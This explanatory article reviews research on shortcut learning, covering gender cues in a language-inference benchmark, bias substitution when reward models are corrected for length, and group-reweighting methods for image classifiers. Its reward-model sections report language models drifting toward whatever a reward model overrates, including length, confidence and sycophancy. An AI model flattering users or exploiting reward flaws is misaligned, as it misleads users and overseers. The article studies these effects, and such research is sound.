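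One premise is about Emerson, "a judge by trade", who "considers the various intricate details of the new art exhibit in the gallery". The hypothesis is "He could consider the intricate details of the art exhibit." The hypothesis is short, repeats most of the premise's wording and contains "could". Judge is also on the list of mostly male occupations. The benchmark's correct label is "neutral", because the premise does not mention Emerson's gender.

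The table gives the 2026 results, including some with extended reasoning, where the model works through intermediate steps before answering. Guessing would score 33.3%.

| Model | Three cues | Five cues | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 61.1% | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 55.8% | 14.9 |
| GPT-5.1 with reasoning | 87.9% | 57.1% | 30.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 54.7% | 22.8 |

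All three models have since been superseded, so the scores may not apply to current ones.

### How much the word "he" could explain

More cues should cause more errors if their effects add up, as they roughly do in image classifiers. But the five-cue and three-cue items also differ in which cues they contain, because every five-cue item has the gender cue and a three-cue item may not.

The gender cue is unusual because it also determines the correct answer. Sun and colleagues built the neutral and entailment items from the same pairs of phrases, but only the entailment premises call the person "he". A neutral item's correct answer is "neutral" only because its premise lacks that pronoun.

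Many readers would disagree with that answer. A pronoun in the hypothesis normally refers to someone in the premise, and if "he" means Emerson, the hypothesis follows. Some of the names make this reading even more natural. The list is supposed to contain only unisex names, but it includes Oliver, Liam and Noah. (It also includes Emma, whom one entailment item calls "he".)

A model that always read "he" as the named person, and made no other mistakes, would get every neutral item wrong and score 66.7%. If the 2026 version also has equal numbers of each answer, neutral items can account for up to 33.3 points of error, which could explain the entire drop from three cues to five for every model. But the five-cue scores in the table are 5.6 to 12.0 points below 66.7%, so at least that much of the error must come from other items.

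The results with reasoning also fit this explanation. Reasoning raised GPT-5.1's accuracy by 17.2 points with three cues but by only 1.3 with five. Reasoning can correct a quick answer based on word overlap, but there is no reason to expect it to change an answer based on an ordinary reading of "he".

Sun and colleagues also tested how GPT-5.1 responds to individual cues. The correct answers were again split evenly among three options, so a model that made no errors would give each answer 33.3% of the time.

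| Cue | "Entailment" | "Neutral" | "Contradiction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter hypothesis | 39.4% | 25.2% | 35.4% |
| Speculative word | 39.5% | 25.8% | 34.7% |
| High word overlap | 43.1% | 21.4% | 35.4% |
| Man, mostly male occupation | 58.9% | 6.3% | 34.8% |
| Man, mostly female occupation | 36.0% | 6.3% | 57.7% |

Gender and occupation have by far the largest effect. GPT-5.1 answered "neutral" only 6.3% of the time, so it got at least 81% of the neutral items wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the gender items were purpose-built while the others came from existing datasets, but it supports the suspicion that this cue causes much of the drop.

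The last two rows also show that GPT-5.1 relies on a stereotype, so the disputed pronoun cannot fully explain its surplus answers. Those answers changed from "entailment" to "contradiction" when the occupation was mostly female. The occupation would make no difference if the model only treated the man in the hypothesis as the person in the premise. Replacing "he" with "she" in MB-Ben's neutral items would show how much the stereotype affects those items, because a model that merely follows the pronoun would still answer "entailment" for a female judge.

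Contradiction items are better evidence about the other cues, because their premises already use "he". In the 2025 version, all four models tested made many more errors on contradiction and neutral items than on entailment items. GPT-4o scored 49.1% overall, so at least 17.6 percentage points of its 50.9% error rate came from entailment or contradiction items. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 34.2%, about the same as always answering "entailment".

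Some of the contradiction labels are debatable too. In one premise, a technician says that hosting 15 free workshops before a deadline would qualify him for grants, but only 6 take place. The hypothesis is that he may qualify after hosting 15. The benchmark labels this a contradiction, although the hypothesis could simply restate the condition. Three of the researchers checked every pair of phrases, but the roughly 4,000 contradiction items come from only 100 pairs, so one doubtful pair affects about 40 items.

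Sun and colleagues also tried to remove the cues' effects. They measured how far each cue shifted a model's average probabilities away from one third per answer, then subtracted a weighted sum of these shifts from the model's probabilities on each item. Correcting GPT-4o for the four cues other than gender raised its accuracy from 49.1% to 58.9%.

Every item contains all four cues, so the correction subtracts the same amounts everywhere and only makes "entailment" a less likely answer. That would help regardless of why the model answered "entailment" too often, so the result does not establish that the cues caused many of the errors. Batch calibration, which adjusts a model's answers without any information about cues, reached 57.8%. The difference was larger for the other three models, at 4 to 15 points, but a bigger uniform adjustment could also explain that.

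The evidence is clearer that language models use superficial patterns when nothing else is available. The 2026 paper *ABCD* describes multiple-choice questions made of random words, with one of four options randomly chosen as correct. Guessing would give a score of 25%, but several of the thirteen open models tested scored above 95% because they picked up patterns in the test's format. But these questions have no core feature, so the result cannot show whether the same patterns would override the meaning of a sensible question.

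### Correcting a reward model for length

Some of the most consequential shortcuts in language models come from *reward models*, which score answers during training. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. If it scores the two answers r₁ and r₂, the probability it assigns to the first being better is 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)), so it is a classifier that predicts which answer is better. Length is a common spurious attribute, because thorough answers tend to be long. Other spurious attributes are a confident tone and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user.

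A language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so it can move towards whatever the reward model overrates. A face classifier does not have this problem, because it has no influence over which photographs it receives.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study what happens when developers correct a reward model for one bias. They compare a language model trained with the original reward to one trained with the corrected reward, and classify the outcome by two changes.

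| True quality of the answers | No other bias changes | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

*Reward bias substitution* means that correcting one bias changes another without improving the answers. The formal definition counts a change in either direction, so a length correction that also made a model less sycophantic and improved its answers would still be a "contaminated" success.

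The main experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and subtracted from the reward a penalty proportional to the answer's length. It included four training runs at each of three penalty strengths, one of which was zero. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the strongest penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 204 | 170 |
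| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |

Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to accuracy. The chance that a correct answer came with more confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65; a chance of 0.5 would mean confidence was uninformative. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy did not change by a statistically significant amount.

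Without the penalty, training left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. It is less certain that confidence rose because it won back lost reward. Leaving out phrases such as "I'm not sure" easily shortens an answer, so a length penalty would encourage this even if confidence did not affect the reward model's scores. Repeating the experiment with such a reward model would separate the two explanations. The same ambiguity arose with image classifiers, where errors from a second shortcut can increase even when the classifier does not rely on it more.

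Lamparth and colleagues also looked for a link between length and sycophancy. They analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts. In each case, other users had judged the person who wrote the post to be at fault. Answers that took that person's side were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy, but it did not noticeably do so in the training experiment. This suggests that a correlation between two biases is not enough to predict substitution.

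### Why a fixed test can miss the problem

A common correction estimates how much each feature, such as length, contributes to the reward on a fixed set of answers, then subtracts length's contribution. On those answers, the estimated effect of length is then exactly zero and the effects of the other features are unchanged, so the correction is guaranteed to pass a test on the same answers. A language model trained with the corrected reward will produce different answers, for which length may be related to the reward differently.

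Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on fixed answers can always distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. They construct four starting language models for which the reward model, the correction and all the results on the fixed answers are identical, yet training leads to a different outcome for each: a success, a contaminated success, a substitution and an overcorrection. The proof does not establish how often such scores fail.

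In their retest, a published length correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. That figure mixes answers to different requests, some of which need longer answers than others. Training a language model depends on how the reward model ranks answers to the same request. When answers were compared within each request, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of these four correlations were stronger than before the correction. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, all five favoured longer answers.

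When the corrected reward models were then used to pick the best of several answers, results on AlpacaEval got worse in two cases and better in two others, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points in one case. This experiment did not measure other biases, so the failures could be overcorrections.

They also reviewed 30 papers on correcting such biases and found none with enough evidence to establish a success by their definition. Twelve of the papers reported better answers after training, and their corrections may well have worked, but they did not track a stated set of other biases.

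### Correcting for length and sycophancy together

If developers know about two biases, they can try to remove both at once. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, did this with a method called DIR. For each bias, a small additional network tries to recover the biased attribute from the reward model's internal representation of two answers, for example which one is longer. The reward model trains to predict people's preferences while making the additional networks' task harder:

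total loss = preference loss + λ₁ × length term + λ₂ × sycophancy term

Each added term estimates how much information the representation contains about that attribute, and both weights were 1.

To create a sycophancy bias, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to one answer in 40% or 80% of the training pairs. The phrase was on the preferred answer in 70% of those pairs. The last column of the table gives accuracy on a test that included pairs with the phrase on the worse answer.

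| Pairs with the phrase | Correction | Correlation of reward with length | Accuracy with the phrase on the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | None | 0.481 | 82.6% |
| | Length only | 0.424 | not reported |
| | Sycophancy only | not reported | 88.6% |
| | Both | 0.445 | 84.4% |
| 80% | None | 0.467 | 79.7% |
| | Length only | 0.408 | not reported |
| | Sycophancy only | not reported | 86.2% |
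| | Both | 0.424 | 85.1% |

The joint correction reduced both biases, though each by less than a correction for that bias alone. With the phrase in 80% of the pairs, it achieved about three quarters of the possible reduction in length correlation and five sixths of the gain in accuracy. With the phrase in 40% of the pairs, it achieved 63% of the reduction but only 30% of the gain. The joint version was the most accurate of the three tested on RM-Bench, a general test for reward models. At the 40% setting, it scored 70.0%, compared with 67.3% for no correction.

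This doesn't contradict the finding that correcting one bias can shift pressure to another, because the missing entries are the ones that would show whether the length correction increased sycophancy or vice versa. The conditions were also favourable, since a fixed phrase is much easier to detect than real flattery, and the researchers inserted it at random, so it had little connection with length. Even so, most of the correlation with length remained.

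The results for the joint correction come from fixed test data, so they cannot rule out substitution during training. Li, Cheng and colleagues did train language models, but with the version corrected only for length. One of them, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged 679 tokens per answer and scored 55.9% on TriviaQA, compared with 754 tokens and 32.6% for the baseline. A direct length penalty gave 47.2%. Shorter answers therefore need not be less accurate on open questions, though they were in the experiment with the smaller Llama model. But these benchmarks did not measure confidence or sycophancy, so the correction for length may or may not have increased those biases.

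## Training methods that use a label for every bias

Developers who have labelled every training example for every bias know each example's group and can make the rare groups count for more in training. They can also supply the biases separately, so that the main network is less likely to learn them, or correct only the network's last layer afterwards. On MultiCelebA, the best of these methods raised accuracy on the fully conflicting group from 19.0% to 82.6% but lowered in-distribution accuracy by nearly 13 percentage points.

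### Reweighting and resampling

The simplest method, *upweighting*, has three steps:

1. Divide the training set into groups by class and bias attributes.
2. Give each example the weight n/n_g, where n is the size of the training set and n_g is the size of the example's group.
3. Train as usual, but minimise the weighted loss.

Every group then has the same total weight. In MultiCelebA, each of the 44,582 young women with high cheekbones gets a weight of 1.5, and each of the 40 young women with low cheekbones gets a weight of 1,674.

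*Upsampling* achieves the same balance by drawing more often from small groups, and subsampling by discarding examples from large ones. Upweighting and upsampling minimise the same loss on average, but an image with a weight of 1,674 dominates any batch it appears in. This may be why upweighting's results on MultiCelebA varied more between training runs. Neither method adds information about the rare groups, so the network sees the same 40 faces repeatedly and can memorise them.

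### GroupDRO

GroupDRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced, aims to minimise the largest group loss and not the average. It adjusts the weights during training:

1. Start with the same weight q_g for every group.
2. At each step, calculate each group's current loss, L_g.
3. Multiply each q_g by exp(η × L_g), where η is a small constant, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Update the network to lower Σ q_g × L_g.

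With η = 0.01, the weight of a group whose loss stays at 0.6 grows by a factor of exp(0.005) per step relative to the weight of a group whose loss stays at 0.1. After 1,000 steps, the ratio between the two weights has grown by a factor of about 150.

On MultiCelebA, plain upweighting did better than GroupDRO, with 78.7% against 74.6% in the CC cell and 79.4% against 78.4% in unbiased accuracy. Kim and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. The smallest groups had low training losses early on, so GroupDRO reduced their weights even though accuracy on new people from these groups was still poor.

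Such early memorisation is plausible because balanced training repeats the rare images often. If each batch were split equally among the four cells, the network would see each of the 150 CC images about 400 times before it had seen every GG image once. Sagawa and colleagues used a strong penalty on large weights to limit memorisation, but Kim and colleagues found that this did not work as intended with so few images.

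Upweighting's four-point advantage could be due to chance, because its CC accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.6 points over only three runs. It also beat GroupDRO on UrbanCars, 80.0% to 75.2% when both biases conflicted, but on Multi-Color MNIST it scored 37.1% and GroupDRO 52.3%. The results show that GroupDRO's more elaborate weighting is not reliably better when there are several biases.

### Treating group losses as competing objectives

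Kim and colleagues' method sets the weights by comparing the directions in which different groups would change the network. The groups are the alignment cells (GG, GC, CG and CC for two biases), each containing both classes. Relying on gender lowers the loss in GG and GC but raises it in CG and CC, whereas recognising cheekbones lowers it in all four. Conflicting directions between cells therefore suggest that the network is using a shortcut.

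The method treats the cell losses as separate objectives. A network is *Pareto optimal* if no change to its parameters would lower one loss without raising another. Finding such a network is impractical in deep learning, so the method aims for a weaker condition, *Pareto stationarity*. It holds if there are weights α_g ≥ 0, summing to 1, for which

Σ α_g ∇L_g = 0.

The gradient ∇L_g is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises L_g fastest, so training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If the weighted gradients sum to zero, no small step can be expected to lower all the losses at once.

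In a network with just two parameters, its reliance on cheekbones and its reliance on gender, the gradient of the loss might be (−1, −3) for an aligned group and (−1, 1) for a conflicting one. Relying more on cheekbones would lower both groups' losses, but relying more on gender would lower the aligned group's loss and raise the conflicting group's.

| Weight of aligned group | Weight of conflicting group | Combined gradient | Squared length | Effect of a training step |
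|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (−1, −1) | 2 | more reliance on cheekbones and gender |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | (−1, 0) | 1 | more reliance on cheekbones only |
| 0 | 1 | (−1, 1) | 2 | more reliance on cheekbones, less on gender |

The weights in the middle row give the shortest combined gradient, because the two groups' opposite effects on gender cancel. If neither group could gain any more from cheekbones, the gradients would be (0, −3) and (0, 1). The same weights would then give a combined gradient of zero, so the network would be Pareto stationary.

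The full method learns the weights along with the network:

1. Start with equal weights. A function called softmax, σ, converts a list of adjustable numbers α into positive weights that sum to 1.
2. At each step, update the network to lower σ(α)ᵀL, the weighted sum of the cell losses.
3. Every few steps (ten on MultiCelebA), also update α to lower σ(α)ᵀL + λ‖σ(α)ᵀ∇L‖². The second term is the squared length of the combined gradient.
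4. At the same time, increase λ in proportion to that squared length, so the second term matters more for as long as the gradients fail to cancel.

The first term in step 3 shifts weight towards cells with a low training loss, the opposite of what GroupDRO does. In MultiCelebA that helps the CC cell, which the network memorises easily. The second term favours cells with small gradients, such as the conflicting group in the example, and memorised cells tend to have small gradients too. The CC cell's weight did rise during training.

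Kim and colleagues also tested the two terms separately. Unbiased accuracy was 79.2% with fixed equal weights, 77.3% with only the first term, 82.3% with only the second and 82.9% with both. The second term alone gave a gain of 3.1 percentage points over fixed weights, compared with 3.7 for both terms. It comes from an existing method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm.

Pareto stationarity does not guarantee that a network is free of shortcuts. A network that has memorised the CC images so well that their gradient is zero meets the definition, because all the weight can be put on that cell, regardless of what the network has learned about gender and age. The argument for the method therefore depends on its empirical results.

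### Results on MultiCelebA

All the methods below except ERM use the gender and age labels. LISA trains on blends of two images that have either the same class but different bias attributes, or different classes but the same bias attributes. DFR retrains the last layer.

| Method | In distribution | GG | GC | CG | CC | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.0% | 98.2% | 89.2% | 58.2% | 19.0% | 63.8% |
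| DFR | 85.5% | 91.3% | 83.6% | 46.7% | 28.5% | 62.5% |
| GroupDRO | 83.5% | 81.2% | 81.2% | 76.7% | 74.6% | 78.4% |
| Upsampling | 82.6% | 79.8% | 81.0% | 76.7% | 75.6% | 78.3% |
| LISA | 84.5% | 82.8% | 83.2% | 79.8% | 77.6% | 80.9% |
| Subsampling | 80.3% | 77.1% | 78.4% | 77.5% | 78.0% | 77.7% |
| Upweighting | 83.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 78.7% | 79.4% |
| Multi-objective method | 84.3% | 82.4% | 85.1% | 81.7% | 82.6% | 82.9% |

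Every method except DFR gains more than 55 points in the CC cell. The unbiased accuracies of these methods range only from 77.7% to 82.9%, so choosing among them matters much less than balancing the groups at all.

Merging the classes improved the multi-objective method but not the others. The method's unbiased accuracy was 79.2% with separate groups for each combination of class and attributes, the same as with fixed equal weights, and 78.6% with groups based on attributes alone. When Kim and colleagues used the merged groups with other methods, CC accuracy fell from 74.6% to 71.8% for GroupDRO and from 78.0% to 67.0% for subsampling. One likely reason is that about 73% of each merged group has high cheekbones, so balancing the groups does not balance the classes.

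On UrbanCars, the multi-objective method was 87.6% accurate when both biases conflicted, compared with 80.8% for LISA. On Multi-Color MNIST, it was 48.1% accurate in the same case, slightly below GroupDRO, but it had the highest unbiased accuracy (80.0%).

### Supplying the biases during training

BAdd, the method that Sarridis and colleagues introduced, leaves the weights alone and changes what the network needs to learn. Normally, the last layer of a network makes its prediction from a list of numbers, the features h, that the earlier layers compute from the image. BAdd works as follows:

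1. For each bias, obtain a second list of numbers that represents the attribute, either from the labels themselves or from a separate network trained to predict them. Add these lists together to get b.
2. Train the main network to predict the target from h + b.
3. Remove b and retrain only the last layer, so that it predicts the target from h alone.

The additive rule for log-odds helps explain why this works. The best prediction adds the evidence from the core feature and from each shortcut. Because b already provides the shortcuts' evidence, h only needs to provide the core feature's.

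The table covers an example with 10,000 images from two equally common classes and two independent biases, each 95% reliable. It shows how strongly the images would influence the network's training if b already made the best use of both biases and h had not learned anything yet.

| Biases that conflict | Images | Probability of the correct label (p) | Pull per image (1 − p) | Total pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
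| None | 9,025 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 25 |
| One | 950 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 475 |
| Both | 25 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 25 |

About 90% of the training signal comes from images on which the two biases disagree. The biases cancel out on these images, so the network can improve its predictions only by learning another feature, such as cheekbone shape. A network trained with BAdd can therefore learn a good deal even when fully conflicting images are extremely rare.

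Sarridis and colleagues explain the benefit by describing how ordinary training fails. A batch with conflicting images pushes the network away from the shortcut, but this raises the loss on the aligned majority, and the next batches push the network back. They observed these spikes in loss when they inserted two conflicting batches every 200 steps. With b present, the loss on aligned images stays low, so later batches do little to reverse the progress.

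They also checked whether h still contained information about colour, using digits with a single colour bias of 99.9%. When they changed the background colour of a test digit, an ordinary network's features changed a lot, with an average cosine similarity of 0.416 between versions (1 means the features point in the same direction). With BAdd, the similarity was 0.973.

GMBM (*Generalized Multi-Bias Mitigation*), from Dwivedi and colleagues, develops this idea further. It trains one additional network per bias and gives more weight to the biases whose features b_j most resemble the image's own features:

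h′ = h + Σ α_j b_j, where α_j is the softmax of the cosine similarities between h and each b_j.

This weighting is a form of *attention*. After training on h′, a second stage trains the main network on h alone and adds a penalty for sensitivity to the biases. For each bias it calculates

l_j = b_j − (h · b_j / ‖h‖²) h,

which is the part of b_j that is perpendicular to h. It then adds 0.01 × Σ (∇L · l_j)² to the loss, where ∇L is now the gradient with respect to h. The penalty is large if moving h slightly in the direction of l_j would change the loss a lot.

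The fixed penalty discourages sensitivity to the known biases but cannot guarantee that none remains, although Dwivedi and colleagues say that it enforces "provable invariance" to them. It also exempts the part of b_j that is parallel to h, which protects useful information but could also protect a shortcut that h already contains.

The table gives accuracy on FB-Biased-MNIST, where the colours of the digit and the background are the biases.

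| Strength of each bias | Ordinary training | Best of four earlier methods | BAdd | GMBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82.5% | 87.6% | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| 95% | 57.9% | 66.0% | 89.0% | 91.5% |
| 99% | 25.5% | 42.0% | 69.5% | 74.6% |

At 99%, only about six of the 60,000 training images conflict on both colours, but roughly 1,200 conflict on exactly one. Most of what the networks learned about shape probably came from those 1,200 images.

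The evidence that GMBM improves on BAdd is weaker than the evidence that both improve on ordinary training. The figures for every method except GMBM match those that Sarridis and colleagues had already published, so the comparison is between separate experiments, possibly with different networks. BAdd's 69.5% has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, while GMBM's result is reported without one. On CelebA gender prediction, GMBM's advantage on conflicting images was only 1.5 points for lipstick and 1.0 for make-up.

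Colour is also easier to separate from a digit's shape than make-up is from a face. But BAdd also worked on more realistic images. Its accuracy on UrbanCars was 87.1% when both biases conflicted, about the same as the multi-objective method's. These papers report no results for BAdd or GMBM on MultiCelebA, so it is unclear how they would handle gender and age together.

### Retraining only the last layer

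*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) leaves most of an ordinary network unchanged. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed the following steps:

1. Train a network with ERM.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Retrain the last layer on a small dataset in which all groups are the same size.

The last layer is a logistic regression on the network's features, so the third step is fast. That step works only if the features already contain enough information about the target, even though the original last layer relied on the shortcut.

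Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images of waterbirds and landbirds. An ordinary network trained with a 95% background bias was 73.8% accurate on the worst group. Its accuracy rose to 93.7% when they replaced the background of the test images with plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. The same change raised the accuracy of a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background from 38.4% to 94.0%. The networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight. Their pretraining on ImageNet probably helped. In tests without pretraining, the features were still mostly good enough, except when the shortcut was perfectly reliable and far simpler than the core feature.

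DFR also needs fewer group labels than GroupDRO. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group* (2023) points out that GroupDRO requires them for the whole training set, while DFR requires them only for the smaller set used in the third step.

Published results for DFR on UrbanCars differ widely, largely because of the choice of that smaller set. Kim and colleagues report an accuracy of 44.5%, which matches the gap that Li and colleagues reported, whereas Alavi reports 86.9%. Kim and colleagues' figure is for images on which both biases conflict, averaged over the two classes, and Alavi's is for the worst of all eight groups. The difference is even larger when the same measure is used for both.

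| | Li and colleagues | Alavi |
|---|---|---|
| Data for retraining the last layer | training set | validation set |
| Images available per group | about 10 | 125 |
| ERM accuracy, both biases conflict | 28.4% | 37.1% |
| DFR accuracy, both biases conflict | 44.5% | 90.6% |

Alavi's version used over twelve times as many balanced images, and the network had not trained on them before. Using new images may matter as much as using more of them. If the network has memorised its rare training images, retraining the last layer on them provides little training signal against the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues found that held-out data worked significantly better than reused training data. The two ERM networks also differed, but by only 9 points, compared with 46 for DFR.

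Kim and colleagues used only training data so that every method had access to the same number of rare examples. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but it understates how well DFR can perform when a balanced set is available. They also used only training data on MultiCelebA, so DFR's poor result there may understate its performance too.

More balanced data cannot help if the features lack the necessary information. In Alavi's cat-and-dog test with four shortcuts, the networks started without pretraining and hardly learned to recognise the animals. DFR reached only 43.6% on the worst group, and GroupDRO reached 34.4%. A network trained with all four shortcuts randomised reached 70.9%, so the task itself was not the main obstacle.

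### What the methods cost

All of these methods need bias labels during training, but not once the classifier is in use. An unlabelled bias can still cause errors. When Kim and colleagues evaluated their MultiCelebA network with open mouths as a third, unlabelled bias, accuracy on the fully conflicting group fell from 82.6% to 70.0%. With smiling as a fourth, accuracy was 43.1%, compared with 29.6% for GroupDRO and 6.0% for ERM.

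Labelling another bias doubles the number of groups and makes the smallest ones much smaller. In the cat-and-dog test, each shortcut matched the label 95% of the time, so in a training set of 8,000 images, the expected number in which all four shortcuts conflicted with the label was 0.05. Upweighting and GroupDRO cannot give more weight to an empty group. Computing time is less of a problem. On MultiCelebA, one pass through the data with the multi-objective method took 67 seconds with two biases, 82 with three and 113 with four.

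Balanced held-out data can also be hard to collect. Alavi's validation set for UrbanCars contained 250 images on which both biases conflicted. In a natural collection with the same 95% biases, only one image in 400 would qualify, so finding 250 would mean checking about 100,000 images. A third bias of the same strength would raise that to about two million.

The loss of in-distribution accuracy can be large. In a population of 10,000 people with the same mix of groups as MultiCelebA's training set, ERM would make about 300 mistakes and the multi-objective method about 1,570. Only about 22 of the 10,000 would be in the CC cell, and the multi-objective method would classify about 14 more of them correctly than ERM would. Most of its additional mistakes would be on GG people, whom ERM classified correctly with the help of gender and age.

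Whether this loss of accuracy matters depends on where the classifier will be used. In the full CelebA dataset, for example, a shortcut based on age would hardly help. If the correlations in the training data hold in use, the developer has to decide how many extra mistakes on the majority are acceptable for better accuracy on a small group. The loss is smaller when the core feature is clearer. On UrbanCars, the multi-objective method's in-distribution accuracy was 91.8%, about 6 points below ERM's.

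Collecting the labels may also raise legal and privacy problems. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation places special restrictions on using data about ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and some other attributes, but not gender or age. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use such specially restricted data to detect and correct bias, but only under strict safeguards and if other data would not be enough. In the United States, lenders generally may not ask loan applicants about their race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgages.

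Sarridis and colleagues suggest training a network on another dataset to predict missing attribute labels. This avoids asking people directly, but it creates sensitive information about them that they did not provide, some of which will be wrong. Even a small error rate matters for rare groups. If 2% of the gender labels in MultiCelebA were wrong, about 60 of the 3,000 GC images would be placed in the CC cell, where only 150 images belong. Gender predicts the correct class in those 60 images, so giving them extra weight would strengthen the shortcut the method is meant to remove.

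## Methods for biases that nobody has labelled

Labels for gender and age identify the attributes that a training method should ignore. Without such labels, no amount of training data is enough on its own to show which features are spurious. Lin, Zhu and colleagues described this limit in *ZIN* (2022), and Alavi proves a simple version of it.

Suppose most people with label A are women with high cheekbones, and most people with label B are men with low cheekbones. Label A might mean "high cheekbones", with gender as a spurious attribute, or it might mean "woman", with cheekbones as the spurious attribute. Both accounts fit the same data, and they give different labels only to men with high cheekbones and women with low ones. Any prediction for these people is right under one account and wrong under the other, so a classifier that is 90% accurate on them under one account is 10% accurate under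 the other. Choosing the feature that better predicts the labels doesn't show which account is right, because labels can be noisy and a spurious attribute may predict them better than the core feature does.

Every method therefore needs information from outside the training data. Some assume that networks learn shortcuts first. Others rely on a developer who knows what kinds of shortcut to expect, a language model to identify which features matter, or edits that don't change the correct answer.

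### Treating early mistakes as signs of bias

Learning from Failure, the method of Nam and colleagues, trains two networks side by side:

1. Train a biased network with a loss that gives more influence to examples it already classifies well. This reinforces whatever it learns first, which the method assumes is a shortcut.
2. Give each example the weight L_b / (L_b + L_m), where L_b is the biased network's loss on it and L_m is the main network's loss.
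3. Train the main network with these weights.

For example, if the biased network assigns a probability of 99% to the correct label of an aligned image and the main network assigns 80%, the image gets a weight of 0.04. If the probabilities for a conflicting image are 5% and 50%, its weight is 0.81.

DebiAN, from Li, Hoogs and Xu, alternates between training a classifier and training a second network to find the classifier's biases. The second network divides each class into two groups on which the classifier's performance differs as much as possible. DebiAN then trains the classifier with more weight on the group where it performs worse. Because the division can change during training, the method can in principle find one bias after another.

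Kim and colleagues tested both methods on MultiCelebA. When gender and age both conflicted, Learning from Failure was 71.5% accurate and DebiAN 45.5%, compared with 19.0% for ERM. DebiAN's figure is hard to interpret because its training was unstable. Its in-distribution accuracy averaged 66.8% over three runs with a standard deviation of 34.1 points, so at least one run must have scored below 50%.

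Learning from Failure came close to GroupDRO, which uses gender and age labels and scored 74.6%. The two were also close when open mouths were added as a third bias, at 60.1% and 61.4% on the group that conflicts with all three biases. But Learning from Failure scored only 5.1% on the fully conflicting group of Multi-Color MNIST. Comparing all four cells helps to explain the difference.

| Test | Neither conflicts | Only gender or left colour conflicts | Only age or right colour conflicts | Both conflict |
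|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiCelebA (gender, age) | 79.8% | 80.2% | 71.7% | 71.5% |
| Multi-Color MNIST (left colour, right colour) | 99.6% | 98.6% | 4.7% | 5.1% |

On both datasets, the method completely removed the effect of one bias and left some of the other. However, a conflict on age lowers performance by only 8 points, compared with 94 for a conflict on the right colour.

One likely reason is that age is much harder to learn than a colour. If the biased network mainly uses gender, most of its mistakes are on people whose gender conflicts with the label, and age still predicts the right answer for 95% of them. Giving these people extra weight encourages the main network to use age. Similarly, if the biased network mainly uses the left colour, the extra weight encourages the main network to use the right colour. But a colour is far easier to learn than a digit's shape, so the main network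 can rely on it almost entirely, whereas age is not as easy a substitute for cheekbones.

The relative strength of the biases probably matters too. Gender and age are equally reliable in MultiCelebA, so the biased network may have learned some of both, which would give the fully conflicting images the highest weights. This would explain why the effect of age fell from 24 points with ERM to 8 with this method. The method also did much better on Multi-Color MNIST when both colours were equally reliable (39.6% on the fully conflicting group), which supports this explanation. Tuning may also have contributed, since Kim and colleagues tuned the method for MultiCelebA but not for Multi-Color MNIST.

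Neither method helped much on UrbanCars. Li and colleagues found that Learning from Failure narrowed the background gap from 15.3 to 11.6 points but widened the object gap from 11.2 to 18.4, as one would expect if the biased network learned the background first. DebiAN's gaps were almost the same as ERM's.

### Knowing which kinds of shortcut to expect

Li and colleagues propose a method for developers who know what kinds of shortcut their data contain but not which images have them. For each kind, they need an edit that changes it, such as replacing a car's background with one typical of the other class. Training a single classifier on all the edited images can work poorly because the edits interfere with each other. For instance, changing an image's texture can make a watermark stand out more.

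Their method, *Last Layer Ensemble*, keeps the edits apart:

1. A shared network computes features from every image.
2. Each kind of edit has its own final layer, trained only on images with that edit. Unedited images also have one.
3. Another layer learns to recognise which edit an image has undergone. Its training doesn't affect the shared features, so they do not adapt to this task.
4. For a new image, the method combines the scores of all the final layers and gives more weight to those whose edit the image seems to resemble.

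On UrbanCars, in-distribution accuracy was 96.7%. Accuracy was 2.1 percentage points lower when only the background conflicted, 2.7 lower when only the object did, and 5.9 lower, at 90.8%, when both did. On images where both conflicted, ERM reached 28.4% and the multi-objective method, which uses labels for both biases, reached 87.6%.

The method also reduced the accuracy lost to every measured shortcut on ImageNet. Adding a watermark lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, compared with 25.4 after ordinary training of the last layer. Altering textures still lowered it by 61.0 points, compared with 69.4. When Li and colleagues averaged the final layers' scores instead of weighting them, the loss from watermarks was 17.8 points. These tests change one cue at a time, so they do not measure errors on images where several cues mislead.

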